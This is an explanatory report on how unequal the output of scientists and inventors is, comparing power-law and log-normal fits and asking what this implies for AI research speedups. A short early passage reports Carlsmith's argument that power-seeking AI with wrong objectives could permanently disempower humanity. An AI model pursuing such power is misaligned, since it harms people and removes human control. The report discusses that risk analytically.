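# What the unequal output of scientists and inventors shows about returns to research skill

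## What an uneven spread of output could show about returns to research skill

A small number of scientists and inventors produce a large share of the papers, patents and breakthroughs in their fields. Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in this inequality because it is one of the few sources of evidence on how much discovery would speed up if AI systems became better researchers than any human. Human researchers have similar brains and often similar training. If some of them still produce many times as much as others, then modest differences in research skill (the qualities that let a researcher produce more with the same time, money and equipment) may lead to very large differences in results. A machine with even more skill might then achieve far more than any person has.

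Published estimates of how much AI could speed up technological progress differ widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a simple model in which a thousandfold increase in AI research effort brings more than a century's worth of progress within a decade. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones considers a case in which machines become infinitely good at the research tasks they already do, and progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. The two figures measure different things, because a thousandfold increase in effort could mean a thousand times as many researchers of ordinary skill. The unequal output of human scientists is relevant only to the effect of greater skill. Jones calls this effect the "marginal returns to intelligence", a term he takes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,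 who asked "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

The answer matters for the risks of AI as well as for its benefits. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-premise argument that AI systems with the wrong objectives could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability of this at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent. His argument concerns systems with "advanced capabilities", which he defines as outperforming the best humans at tasks that grant significant power when done at an advanced level. He lists scientific research first among these tasks, followed by engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.

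Carlsmith does not try to measure how much power superhuman research would bring, and he admits that his standard is imprecise. If such research sped up discovery only slightly, an AI system capable of it would have little advantage over a well-funded human laboratory, and the danger would have to come from the other tasks on the list. If it compressed decades of progress into months, the system could develop new technologies long before anyone else had a defence against them.

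### Three shapes of distribution

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough that a few cases hold a large share of the total. Human height is not distributed this way. The physicist Mark Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. If a hundred towns have 10,000 inhabitants each, adding New York, with 8 million, raises the total from 1 million to 9 million, and New York holds 89 percent of it. Adding the tallest man on record to a hundred men of 180 centimetres raises their average height by less than one centimetre.

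A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply, just as a bell curve arises when they add. Suppose the median researcher writes 10 papers and each standard deviation above the median doubles the number. Then about 16 percent of researchers write more than 20 papers, 2.3 percent write more than 40, and roughly one in 740 writes more than 80.

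In a power law, the share of cases above x falls as a fixed power of x. With a power of 2, doubling the threshold always cuts the share to a quarter, however high the threshold already is. Newman reports exponents for most natural power laws that correspond to powers between 1 and 2, so this example sits at the thin end of the usual range. Its tail still outlasts the log-normal one:

| Papers written | Share of researchers above this, log-normal | Share above this, power law |
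|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 16% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 80 | 0.13% | 1% |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.25% |

In a sample of two hundred researchers, it would be hard to tell the two curves apart at 40 papers, but at 160 papers the power law predicts about eighty times as many people as the other curve does. Anyone extending a curve past the best human therefore needs to know which curve is right, and the data seldom settle that. Newman's later paper with Aaron Clauset and Cosma Shalizi, *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), explains that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that the usual method of fitting a straight line doesn't show whether the data follow one. Log-normal distributions usually seem to fit measures of human performance better, according to *How much do people differ in productivity?*, in which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises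 a longer literature review.

*How much does performance differ between people?*, the review by Max Daniel and Todd, also shows that calling a measure "heavy-tailed" gives little information about how unequal it is. Across the heavy-tailed measures they collected, the top 1 percent of people hold anything from 4 percent to more than 80 percent of the total. The lowest share, 4.0 percent, is for papers by scientists with long careers. The share is 3.7 percent for the output of cooks and others in jobs of medium complexity, which follows a bell curve.

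### Output after the fact and output expected in advance

Daniel and Todd distinguish two distributions that discussions of star scientists tend to confuse. Ex-post output is what people actually produced. Ex-ante output is what an observer could have expected them to produce, given everything measurable beforehand. The two can differ greatly, as in a lottery where a thousand people each buy one ticket for a single $1,000 prize. One person wins all the money, but before the draw each could expect exactly $1. If some people buy two tickets, they can expect twice as much as those who buy one. The spread in expected winnings then matches the spread in tickets, which may be narrow, and not the extreme spread in actual winnings.

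The same can hold for research even where ability matters. Suppose that output equals intelligence multiplied by luck, that intelligence follows a bell curve, and that luck is independent of it and log-normal. Output will then have a heavy tail, and intelligence will predict it. But a person's expected output, given their intelligence, is that intelligence times average luck, so expected output also follows a bell curve. Daniel and Todd also describe an opposite case, in which output is the product of a hundred independent factors and an observer can measure fifty of them. The predictions are then heavy-tailed too, because the product of fifty factors is already heavy-tailed. Their best guess is that expected output is often heavy-tailed in complex work such as science, though they say this rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed.

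A narrow ex-ante spread could mean that people differ little in anything that matters, or that they differ a great deal in something no existing test captures. The distinction makes no difference to an employer choosing between applicants, but it matters for a forecast about AI, because a developer might build into a machine a quality that no one knows how to detect in a job candidate.

### From human scientists to AI in four steps

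Using the unequal output of scientists to argue that superhuman AI would bring large gains requires four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The spread in output is real. Counts of papers, patents and citations test this. The result depends on what one counts and among whom: many people who have published a paper have published very few, so a sample that includes them and a sample of career scientists give different spreads.

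2. The spread comes from lasting differences between people. It could instead come from luck, or from cumulative advantage, the process by which early success brings resources and attention that cause more success. Mathematical models show which of these processes could produce the known spread at all. Career records show whether the same people keep outperforming others once chance has had time to average out. Even a difference that lasts for decades may be a difference in funding or colleagues.

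3. Those differences are of a kind that AI systems can have. Reasoning ability and memory plainly qualify, and so may research taste, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and at learning from the results. A famous name or an old friendship with the director of a telescope is harder to put into a machine. Test scores from before a career begins help here, because they measure a mental ability before reputation can add to it. The record of AI systems that already do research is more direct.

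4. The relation continues above the human range and speeds up whole fields. Human careers cannot test the first half of this claim, since the data stop at the best human, and forecasts of superhuman research have to assume an answer. Natural experiments, in which a field suddenly loses some of its best people, bear on the second half. So do studies of research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers, which has been falling.

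A race for priority shows why the second half needs its own evidence. A mathematician who publishes a theorem one month before a rival gets all the credit, and her output rises by a whole theorem, but the field gets the theorem only one month sooner.

Carlsmith thinks minds much better than ours are possible, partly because artificial systems need not share the brain's limits. The brain has to fit inside the skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second. He also cites the variation in ability among humans and between species. But he uses "intelligence" to mean a cluster of abilities such as planning and learning, not success in reaching objectives, so a much more intelligent researcher in this sense need not be much more productive. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his site Noahpinion, doubts that extra intelligence helps with every task.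 If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, then on some tasks even a model with unlimited computing power may do little better than a thoughtful person. Smith expects AI to surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics, but thinks it may never become much better than people at deciding where to get lunch. Research includes both kinds of task. More thought helps almost without limit in working on a proof, but no researcher can extract more than a limited amount of information from a small, noisy clinical trial.

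Jones gives the most explicit account of how better researchers would affect a whole field. His model divides research into many tasks and makes the rate of progress a kind of average of the output at each. The type of average depends on how much slow tasks hold up the others. When they do so strongly, it is the harmonic mean, in which the smallest values dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the average rises only to 2. If machines account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely good at their present tasks multiplies the rate of progress by 2.25, the figure quoted earlier. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that humans now do, the maximum multiple rises to 4, and if it takes over 90 percent of them, the maximum is 225.

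In this model, the share of research that AI can do matters more than how well it does that share. Jones therefore sees room for enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and for perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work. His case for strong bottlenecks rests partly on estimates across hundreds of fields from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. Those estimates come from differences between human collaborators, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also draws on his own field, economics. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

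### Output spread and return to ability

Studies of researchers report their results in many different units. To compare them, this report uses the output spread, e^s, where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. The output spread is the ratio between the outputs of two researchers who are one standard deviation apart in log output. With s = 1.3, it is about 3.7.

Suppose that a measure of ability, such as a test score, has a correlation of r with log output, and that log output has a standard deviation of s. A researcher who scores one standard deviation higher will then have, on average, a log output that is higher by rs. The return to ability, meaning the factor by which output rises with each standard deviation of measured ability, is therefore e^(rs). With s = 1.3 and r = 0.3, it is about 1.5, so the return to ability can be modest even when output varies widely.

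The gap between the two numbers widens quickly with extrapolation. At four standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches, an output spread of 3.7 compounds to a factor of 181, while a return to ability of 1.5 compounds to a little under 5. A forecaster who treats the whole spread as skill and one who counts only what a test predicts would thus disagree almost fortyfold about the same researcher, even within the human range.

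Estimates of both s and r vary a good deal between studies. Daniel and Todd calculate that, among physicists with long careers, a scientist at the 99th percentile writes 3.8 times as many papers as the median. The 99th percentile of a bell curve lies 2.33 standard deviations above its middle, so s is the natural logarithm of 3.8, divided by 2.33, or 0.57, and the output spread is only about 1.8. For citations, where the ratio is 7.5, the spread is about 2.4. Psychologists disagree about r even for ordinary jobs. Daniel and Todd cite two analyses of broadly the same data that found correlations of 0.22 and 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. The results differ because the analysts corrected differently for unreliable measurements and for employers having already screened the workers. If those correlations held for log output with s = 1.3, the return to ability would be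 1.3 or 1.9, respectively.

Neither number cleanly measures the effect of research skill. The output spread normally overstates it, because luck and resources also widen the spread. The return to ability comes out too low when a test misses part of what makes a good researcher, but cumulative advantage can make it too high. For example, if a slightly abler student wins a place in a better laboratory, and the laboratory then doubles her output, the whole gain counts in the correlation as an effect of her ability.

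## Counts of papers, patents and citations

### Lotka's law and Price's law

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka made one of the first counts of scientific output. He counted the entries for each chemist whose name began with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a journal that summarises the chemical literature. Of the 6,891 chemists, 3,991 had one entry. The number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² times the number with one, a pattern that became known as Lotka's law. Under this law, about 608 of every 1,000 authors write one paper, 152 write two, 68 write three and 38 write four. Lotka did the same for 1,325 physicists in a history of their field that listed only outstanding work up to 1900. The best-fitting exponent of n was 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists.

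Lotka fitted his curves for chemists and physicists without the most productive people. In *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), Bensman and Smolinsky show that he stopped at 30 papers for the chemists, although one of them had 346. Chemists above that limit had written 17 percent of all the papers. For the physicists he stopped at 17, although the highest count was 48. Lotka explained that so few people had higher counts that chance fluctuations became excessive. He also noted in a footnote that there were more extremely productive authors than his law predicted. He thought they might need separate treatment, because he had credited joint papers to the senior author alone. The Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, who was the chemist with 346 entries, did not produce them alone.

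The omission matters more for Lotka's law than for most curves, because the average number of papers per author under this law keeps growing as the maximum rises. If the most productive author has 30 papers, the average is 2.5. If the most productive has 346, the average is 3.9. The law therefore gives no definite figure for the share of papers that the top 1 percent write. Bensman and Smolinsky's totals for the chemists show that the top 1 percent, 69 people, wrote between 10 and 24 percent of the papers.

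In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme rule, now called Price's law: half the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors. Thus 10 people write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people write half in a field of 10,000. Lotka's data contradict this. The square root of his 6,891 chemists is 83, but the top 83 wrote at most 26 percent of the papers, as did the top 36 physicists. His sample of chemists even favoured Price's law, because it covered only two letters of the alphabet and the square root is a larger fraction of a small group than of a large one. In the complete index, a still smaller fraction of the chemists would need to have written half the papers.

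### Why a straight line does not establish a power law

Lotka found his exponents by plotting the logarithm of the number of authors against the logarithm of the number of papers and drawing the best straight line through the points. A power law forms a straight line on such a plot, and Bensman and Smolinsky calculate that Lotka's line accounts for 99 percent of the variation among the chemists.

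A log-normal distribution can pass the same test. On this plot it forms a parabola whose slope steepens by 0.69/s² each time output doubles, where s is again the standard deviation of log output. With s = 1.5 the slope changes by only 0.3 per doubling, which ordinary scatter in the data can easily hide. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018), in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, simulated citations to 150,000 papers by drawing from a log-normal distribution. They then fitted a power law to the papers with between 50 and 400 citations. It matched most of the 1,500 most-cited papers closely and clearly failed only for the last 20. A researcher who dropped those last points as too noisy, as Lotka did with his, would drop the only visible evidence against a power law.

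The test that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman devised avoids the straight line. It has three steps.

1. Find where the power law begins. For each possible starting value, the analyst calculates the exponent that makes the data above it most probable. The analyst then keeps the starting value that leaves the smallest gap between the fitted curve and the data.
2. Check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. The analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits each one in the same way, and records how many have a larger gap than the real data. If 10 percent or fewer do, the power law is a poor description.
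3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal, by calculating how probable the data are under each curve and whether the difference could be due to chance.

The last step is necessary because several curves may fit a small sample. Passing the second step shows only that the data do not rule out a power law.

### What better tests find

Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, tested the shape of the distribution of article counts on an unusually complete set of careers. They studied 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship between 2001 and 2023 and had together published 2.4 million articles. Each had at least ten articles and at least ten years between the first and the last. The median was 68 articles, and a log-normal distribution with s = 0.75 described the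 counts well. Of 10,000 artificial samples drawn from that distribution, 46 percent fitted it less closely than the real data did. The log-normal ranked first among eleven candidate distributions, a power law for the upper tail alone ranked second, and a power law for the whole range ranked last.

An s of 0.75 means an output spread of 2.1, part of which comes from differences between fields. The median researcher had 126 articles in health sciences but 36 in linguistics, literature and the arts. Judging from the medians of the eight main fields, such differences account for about a quarter of the variance in log output. Within a typical field, s is then about 0.65 and the output spread about 1.9, close to the 1.8 for the physicists with long careers in Daniel and Todd's review. On the fitted curve, the 164 most productive researchers wrote about 4 percent of the articles, far less than the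 half predicted by Price's law.

These are successful scientists, and the fellowship committees chose them partly for their output, so a broader sample would probably show a wider spread and might have a different tail. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (Petersen, Wang and Stanley, 2009) covers about 350,000 articles in six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Physical Review Letters*. It divides the credit for each article equally among its authors, so one of four authors receives a quarter of a paper. A log-normal distribution fit most authors' totals, but above one whole paper's worth of credit, which about 8 percent of authors reached, the tail was heavier and looked like a power law. In that tail, the share of authors above a given level was roughly inversely proportional to the 1.6th power of that level.

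Some of that heavy tail may be an artefact of how Petersen and colleagues identified authors. They used surname and initials, so several people called J. Wang would be counted as one very productive author. They expected such errors to have a negligible effect on their estimates, but merged names distort the distribution most at the very top, where few real people have comparable totals. They also didn't compare the power law in the tail with other curves, as the third step of the test above requires.

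### The dispute in organisational psychology

The largest collection of counts comes from psychologists who study performance at work. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) argued that performance follows a power law. The field had long assumed a bell curve, and some researchers even adjusted or removed data on exceptional workers to make it fit. The paper's samples of researchers covered 490,185 people in 54 fields, and it counted each person's articles in the five leading journals of their field between January 2000 and June 2009. In agriculture, 460 of the 25,006 researchers had ten or more articles, while a bell curve predicts about 35.

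A power law fitted better than a bell curve in all 54 fields, but this was a weak test. The samples included only researchers with at least one article, and in 53 of the 54 fields the median researcher had exactly one. Almost any lopsided curve would have fitted better than a symmetrical one, and O'Boyle and Aguinis didn't try any lopsided curve other than the power law for the researchers.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results might come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They argued that a measure of job performance has to reflect what people do and combine many behaviours, whereas a count of articles in five journals records a result. They accepted that the counts were very far from a bell curve, but concluded that performance as they defined it does follow one.

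Both sides could be right about scientists, because the quality of their work might vary along a bell curve while their publication counts vary much more. This could happen because small improvements in the work produce large gains in output, or because luck and resources add further variation. Publication counts alone fit both explanations, but the first would support the argument for large returns to research skill and the second would weaken it.

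Aguinis and his colleagues gradually gave up the strict claim about power laws. *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations* (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) still proposed an underlying power law. *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) applied the first two steps of the Clauset test to 229 samples, including the same 54 research fields. By the usual 10 percent threshold, 34 of the 54 fields fit a power law poorly. In some of the others, the power law covers only a small group at the top. In urology, for example, it begins at 12 articles, while the average is 2.2. The paper also states that it uses "power law" loosely, for any heavy-tailed distribution in which a small elite produces most of the output.

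In 2017, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven distributions on all 229 samples in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*. Only five samples were pure power laws. The most common result was a power law with an exponential cutoff, which starts like a power law but later falls much faster, so that extreme values become rare. They put 34 of the 54 research fields in this category, classed nine as log-normal, three as pure power laws and one as exponential, and could not decide about the other seven.

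Most of these classifications depend on a tie-breaking rule. Closeness of fit alone left 41 of the 54 research fields undecided, and nine of the other 13 were log-normal. When several curves fitted about equally well, Joo and colleagues chose the one that can take fewer shapes, which favours the power law with a cutoff over the log-normal. The rule raised the share of correct answers on simulated data from 58 to 91 percent, but its success on real data depends on how common each shape is, which is the point in dispute. The safest conclusion is that pure power laws are rare in these counts, and that the data seldom show which of the other curves is correct.

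### How the shape affects the share of the top researchers

The two main candidates lead to different formulas for the share of output that the top 1 percent produce. In a log-normal distribution, the threshold for the top 1 percent lies 2.33 standard deviations above the median researcher. Now consider papers instead of people. More papers belong to productive authors, so if one picks a paper at random, its author will tend to be more productive than an author picked at random. For a log-normal distribution, this moves the middle of the bell curve up by exactly s standard deviations. The threshold is then only 2.33 − s standard deviations above the middle, and the top 1 percent of people hold a share of

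Φ(s − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a power law in which the share of people above a given output falls as the power a of that output, the top 1 percent hold

0.01^(1 − 1/a).

This second formula works only if a is greater than 1. Lotka's law falls exactly on that boundary, because his exponent of 2 applies to the number of authors with exactly n papers, which corresponds to a = 2 − 1 = 1.

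The same formulas, with other thresholds, give the shares of smaller elites:

| Distribution | Top 1% | Top 0.01% | Top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, s = 0.75 | 6% | 0.15% | 0.003% |
| Log-normal, s = 1 | 9% | 0.33% | 0.009% |
| Log-normal, s = 1.5 | 20% | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Power law, a = 1.6 | 18% | 3.2% | 0.56% |

A log-normal distribution with s = 1 and a power law with a = 2 give the top 1 percent of researchers almost the same share of total output. For the top one in a million, the shares differ by a factor of 11. The average researcher in that group would produce about 90 times as much as the average researcher overall under the log-normal, and 1,000 times as much under the power law. Few samples of scientists include even a million people, so there is almost no evidence about the range where the two distributions differ most.

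The top 1 percent's share also varies greatly with what is measured, from 4 to more than 80 percent across the heavy-tailed measures in Daniel and Todd's review. If all those measures were log-normal, these shares would correspond to values of s from 0.57 to about 3.2, and to output spreads from 1.8 to about 24. With an output spread of 1.8, a researcher three standard deviations above the median writes about six times as many papers as the median. With a spread of 24, the factor would be more than 13,000. Applying a figure from one kind of measure to another can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

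### Patents and citations

Counts of patents per inventor are distributed much like counts of papers. The physicist William Shockley counted both at large laboratories in the 1950s and found roughly log-normal distributions. The value of individual inventions is much more unequal. In *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) compared eight sets of data on the returns from inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The top 10 percent accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns, which corresponds to values of s from about 1.2 to 2.8 if returns are log-normal. Among the Brazilian researchers, the fitted curve implies that the top 10 percent wrote about 30 percent of the articles.

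Scherer and Harhoff's figures describe inventions, so they do not show that inventors differ this much in skill. One inventor may produce a worthless patent one year and a very valuable one the next. If value were entirely due to chance, the distribution across patents would look the same, but inventors with many patents would differ far less in the average value of their patents. The figures do show how much counting every patent equally can hide.

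Citations are a rough measure of a paper's importance. Petersen and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its journal and year, then split the result among its authors. In *Physical Review Letters*, the author listed as S. Weinberg came first with a score of 313 from 49 papers. J. I. Cirac had about twice as many papers, 97, but scored only 67. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, J. M. McCord ranked third on the basis of a single paper, which had at least 20 times the average number of citations.

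Citation scores had a slightly heavier tail (a of about 1.5) than paper counts (a of about 1.6). Both measures cover only careers within a single journal, so they are of little use for judging people who published their best work elsewhere. Citations also add a new source of inequality, because scientists may cite a paper for its author's fame, which would raise the score even if the quality of the work stayed the same.

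### What the counts leave out

Most seriously, counts omit the value of the work. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito argue that papers reporting real breakthroughs are so rare that most countries and institutions produce fewer than one a year. Most other papers are intermediate steps towards a breakthrough. A scientist who reports an experiment in five short papers gets five times the count of a colleague who reports the same experiment in one, although their contributions are equal. Counts could also understate the differences between researchers. If the best researchers choose harder problems, they may publish no more than others, and their advantage will appear only in the importance of what they find.

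Because breakthroughs are so rare, Rodríguez Navarro and Brito propose estimating their probability from the citations to ordinary papers. This assumes that a breakthrough is an extreme case of normal research, and they see support for that in the single log-normal curve that fits both the most-cited 1 percent of papers and the rest. They also infer that science needs its ordinary researchers as well as its most outstanding ones. The curve can't show this, because one smooth curve can also fit values that don't depend on each other, such as the heights of people who have never met.

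Shared authorship makes it unclear whose output a count measures. Lotka gave all the credit to the senior author, O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit, and Petersen and colleagues split it equally. None of these rules divides credit by what each person did. The choice of rule matters most for the most productive researchers, who have the most collaborators. Among the Brazilian researchers, the average number of different co-authors rises with the number of articles to the power of 1.3, so a researcher with twice as many articles has about 2.5 times as many co-authors. Frota and colleagues think it more likely that high output attracts collaborators than that collaborators cause high output. But they base this on career totals, which they note cannot show whether working with more people later leads a given researcher to publish more. If it does, part of the apparent output of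 the most productive scientists is the work of others.

Honorary authorship, in which a paper names someone who made no real contribution to it, distorts the figures further. Suppose ten junior researchers in a laboratory each write two papers a year, and custom puts the laboratory head's name on every paper. The head will then have twenty papers a year, ten times as many as any of the junior researchers. Splitting the credit for each paper equally reduces this error but doesn't remove it, since the head still receives a share of every paper.

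People who leave research affect the counts differently, because a career total depends on both how fast someone publishes and how long they stay. If two scientists each write three papers a year, and one leaves after three years while the other stays for forty, their totals are 9 and 120. The thirteenfold difference does not measure how well either worked while in research. Many of the authors with a single article in the samples of O'Boyle and Aguinis may be former students who went into other jobs, or scientists who usually publish in other journals. The Brazilian study avoids most of this problem by requiring at least ten articles over ten years, but this also excludes anyone who left early because they were bad at research. None of these samples include people who tried research but never published.

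## Models of how a few researchers come to produce so much

Publication counts show how unequal researchers' output is, but not why, because several processes can produce the same kind of lopsided curve. Researchers may differ modestly in many skills whose effects multiply. Early success may bring resources that lead to more success, even among people of equal ability. Where one person's work reaches a large market, small differences in quality may bring large differences in reward.

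These explanations have different consequences for an AI system more skilled than any human. If output is the product of several skills, a system slightly better than people at each of them could produce many times as much. If success leads to more success, extra skill might add little. If rewards exaggerate differences in quality, a scientist's pay or fame is a poor guide to what more skill would achieve.

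### Skills that multiply

William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, proposed the multiplicative explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the study of large laboratories mentioned earlier. His figures for Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, are typical. Over four years, 161 staff published 258 papers, an average of 1.6 each, and more than a third of the staff published nothing (reproduced in Clarence Zener, *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, 1968).

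Shockley suggested that producing a paper means clearing a series of hurdles. An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, gives his list of what a researcher needs:

1. the ability to think of a good problem
2. the ability to work on it
3. the ability to recognise a worthwhile result
4. the judgement to stop and write up the results
5. the ability to write adequately
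6. the ability to learn from criticism
7. the determination to submit the paper to a journal
8. the persistence to make the changes that the journal asks for

If a researcher clears the first hurdle with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. A researcher who is 50 percent more likely than a colleague to clear each of the eight hurdles will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). For example, someone with a 60 percent chance of clearing each hurdle completes 1.7 percent of projects, while someone with a 90 percent chance completes 43 percent. Shockley later became notorious for promoting eugenics, but this arithmetic does not depend on where differences in skill come from.

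The figure of 26 depends on the assumed advantage of 50 percent, which Shockley chose for illustration. Publication counts for established scientists suggest a smaller advantage. Among the Brazilian researchers whom Frota and colleagues studied, output within a typical field was spread by a factor of about 1.9. If eight independent factors contributed equally to that spread, a researcher one standard deviation above the middle on any one factor would be about 26 percent better at it. Someone that far above the middle on all eight would publish 6.3 times as much as the median researcher.

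The output spread also depends on whether the skills are correlated. Suppose one standard deviation does mean 50 percent better. If the eight skills are unrelated, few people are good at all of them, so the output spread is only 3.1, and about one researcher in 430 produces at least 26 times the median. If the same people are always good at everything, the output spread is 26, and one researcher in six produces that much. AI developers don't have to wait for a rare combination of talents to turn up in one person, so they could in principle build a system that is well above the human average at every step.

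Because the factors multiply, one very weak factor makes the whole product small. A brilliant experimenter who never writes anything up publishes nothing. Collaboration reduces this problem. In reply to a reader who raised it, the ecologist pointed out that a poor writer can look for a co-author who writes well. AI systems can likewise have human collaborators who make up for their weaknesses.

### When only some factors improve

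AI systems are unlikely to improve equally at every step of research. Suppose a system becomes ten times better at three of the factors, such as finding problems, analysing data and writing, while everything else stays the same. If output is the product of all the factors, it rises 1,000-fold (10 × 10 × 10). The unchanged factors do not reduce this gain, because they multiply output by the same amount before and after.

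*Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes with a loss at each step, concludes that if several stages improve, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. Strict multiplication doesn't have this consequence, since doubling any factor always doubles the output. A bottleneck requires some further limit, and there are at least three plausible kinds:

- A factor may have a maximum. No one can clear a hurdle more than 100 percent of the time, so a researcher who already clears three hurdles half the time can at most double each rate, for an eightfold gain.
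- The stages may take up time one after another. If three of them each take a quarter of the time that a paper needs, making each ten times faster cuts the total to 32.5 percent. Output then rises 3.1 times, and it could never rise more than fourfold.
- One stage may have a fixed capacity. If a laboratory can run only twice as many experiments as it does now, and every paper needs the same number of experiments, output can only double.

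| Assumption | Gain from tenfold improvement in three factors |
|---|---|
| All factors multiply freely | 1,000 times |
| The three factors are success rates, now at 50 percent | at most 8 times |
| The three stages take three quarters of the time | 3.1 times |
| Another stage can handle only twice the present work | at most 2 times |

The case in which stages take time is a small version of Jones's model, where slow tasks hold back fast ones. Data on human careers cannot show which of these assumptions is correct, because no human is ten times better than other good researchers at three skills and ordinary at the rest.

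### Zener's upper limits

Zener assumed that each factor can take any value from zero up to a maximum, and that all these values are equally common. The average value of each factor is then half its maximum. With n independent factors, the best possible researcher therefore produces 2ⁿ times the average output.

Three factors were enough to fit Shockley's data. With three, the maximum at Los Alamos would be 8 times the average of 1.6 papers, or 13 papers in four years, and Zener found that the resulting curve closely matched the real one. He was pleased that the number was three, because he had told students for years that success in research takes curiosity, the ability to learn, and intellectual vigour.

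Extrapolation depends heavily on whether output has an upper limit. In Zener's three-factor model, the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of √3, which gives an output spread of 5.7. A forecaster who assumed a log-normal distribution with that spread would expect a researcher three standard deviations above the median to produce about 180 times the median, but the best possible researcher in the model produces only 14.5 times the median.

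In *Statistical Theories of Success*, Zener (1970) later applied the model to Lotka's 6,891 chemists. Each had at least one paper, so Zener counted only the papers after the first. The average was 2.3. Abderhalden, the most productive chemist, had 345, or 149 times the average. Seven factors allow a maximum of 128 times the average and eight allow 256, so Zener concluded that there were eight. The model needed seven factors to fit data on 1,539 members of an association of clinical chemists.

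Zener took the three factors in Shockley's data to be personal, because people in one laboratory share the same surroundings. The clinical chemists worked in different places, so he attributed their four extra factors to the environment, perhaps time for research, facilities, technical help and stimulating colleagues. He took the eighth factor for Lotka's chemists to be how far a person's interests overlapped with the fields that *Chemical Abstracts* covered.

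If this is right, most of the inequality among Lotka's chemists had little to do with research skill. A chemist with the greatest possible curiosity, knowledge and drive, but average circumstances, would produce 8 times the average. The remaining factor of 32 would come from circumstances.

The evidence for this division is weak, however. The number of factors depends on one man, Abderhalden. If he had published 50 fewer papers, seven factors would have been enough. The labels are also guesses. Shockley listed eight personal requirements, but Zener explained the same data with three. The staff at Los Alamos also may not have had equal opportunity to publish, since some of those without papers may have been doing secret work.

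Zener said the idea of a limit on the personal factors shocked him, but he supported it with psychological research suggesting that the best people can do on basic mental tasks is not far above the average. In his view, large differences appear only when a job requires many such tasks in a row. He imagined a difficult job that requires 20 separate abilities. Someone in the upper half of the population on all 20 would be about 2,800 times as successful as the average person, but fewer than one person in a million would qualify.

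If the limit comes from the human brain, AI need not share it, but if it comes from the task, it applies to any researcher, human or machine. For example, if a chemist already recognises 80 percent of the worthwhile results in her data, even a perfect machine can recognise only a quarter more.

### Success that leads to more success

Heavy tails can also arise without multiplied skills. In *On a class of skew distribution functions* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon observed that the distribution of papers per scientist has the same lopsided shape as the distribution of word counts in a text. Talent cannot explain the word counts, and Simon conjectured that if such different phenomena have anything in common, it can only be the structure of the random process behind them.

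*A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), by the historian Price, models a field that new authors keep entering with one paper each, while those already there write more. An author's chance of writing the next paper is proportional to how many they already have, so someone with ten papers is ten times as likely to write it as someone with one. Early leads that arise by chance keep growing, and the distribution of papers per author eventually has a power-law tail.

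Price also gives a simple example that starts with complete equality:

1. Each researcher has an urn with one red ball and one black ball, and draws a ball at random.
2. A red ball means a success, such as a published paper. The researcher puts it back, adds another red ball and draws again. The chance of success therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on.
3. A black ball means a failure, and the researcher stops.

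The share of researchers with at least n successes is 1/(n + 1). Of 1,000 researchers, about 500 will have no success, 333 will have at least two, 91 at least ten, and 10 at least a hundred. These differences arise even though every urn was identical at the start and the researchers' skill played no part.

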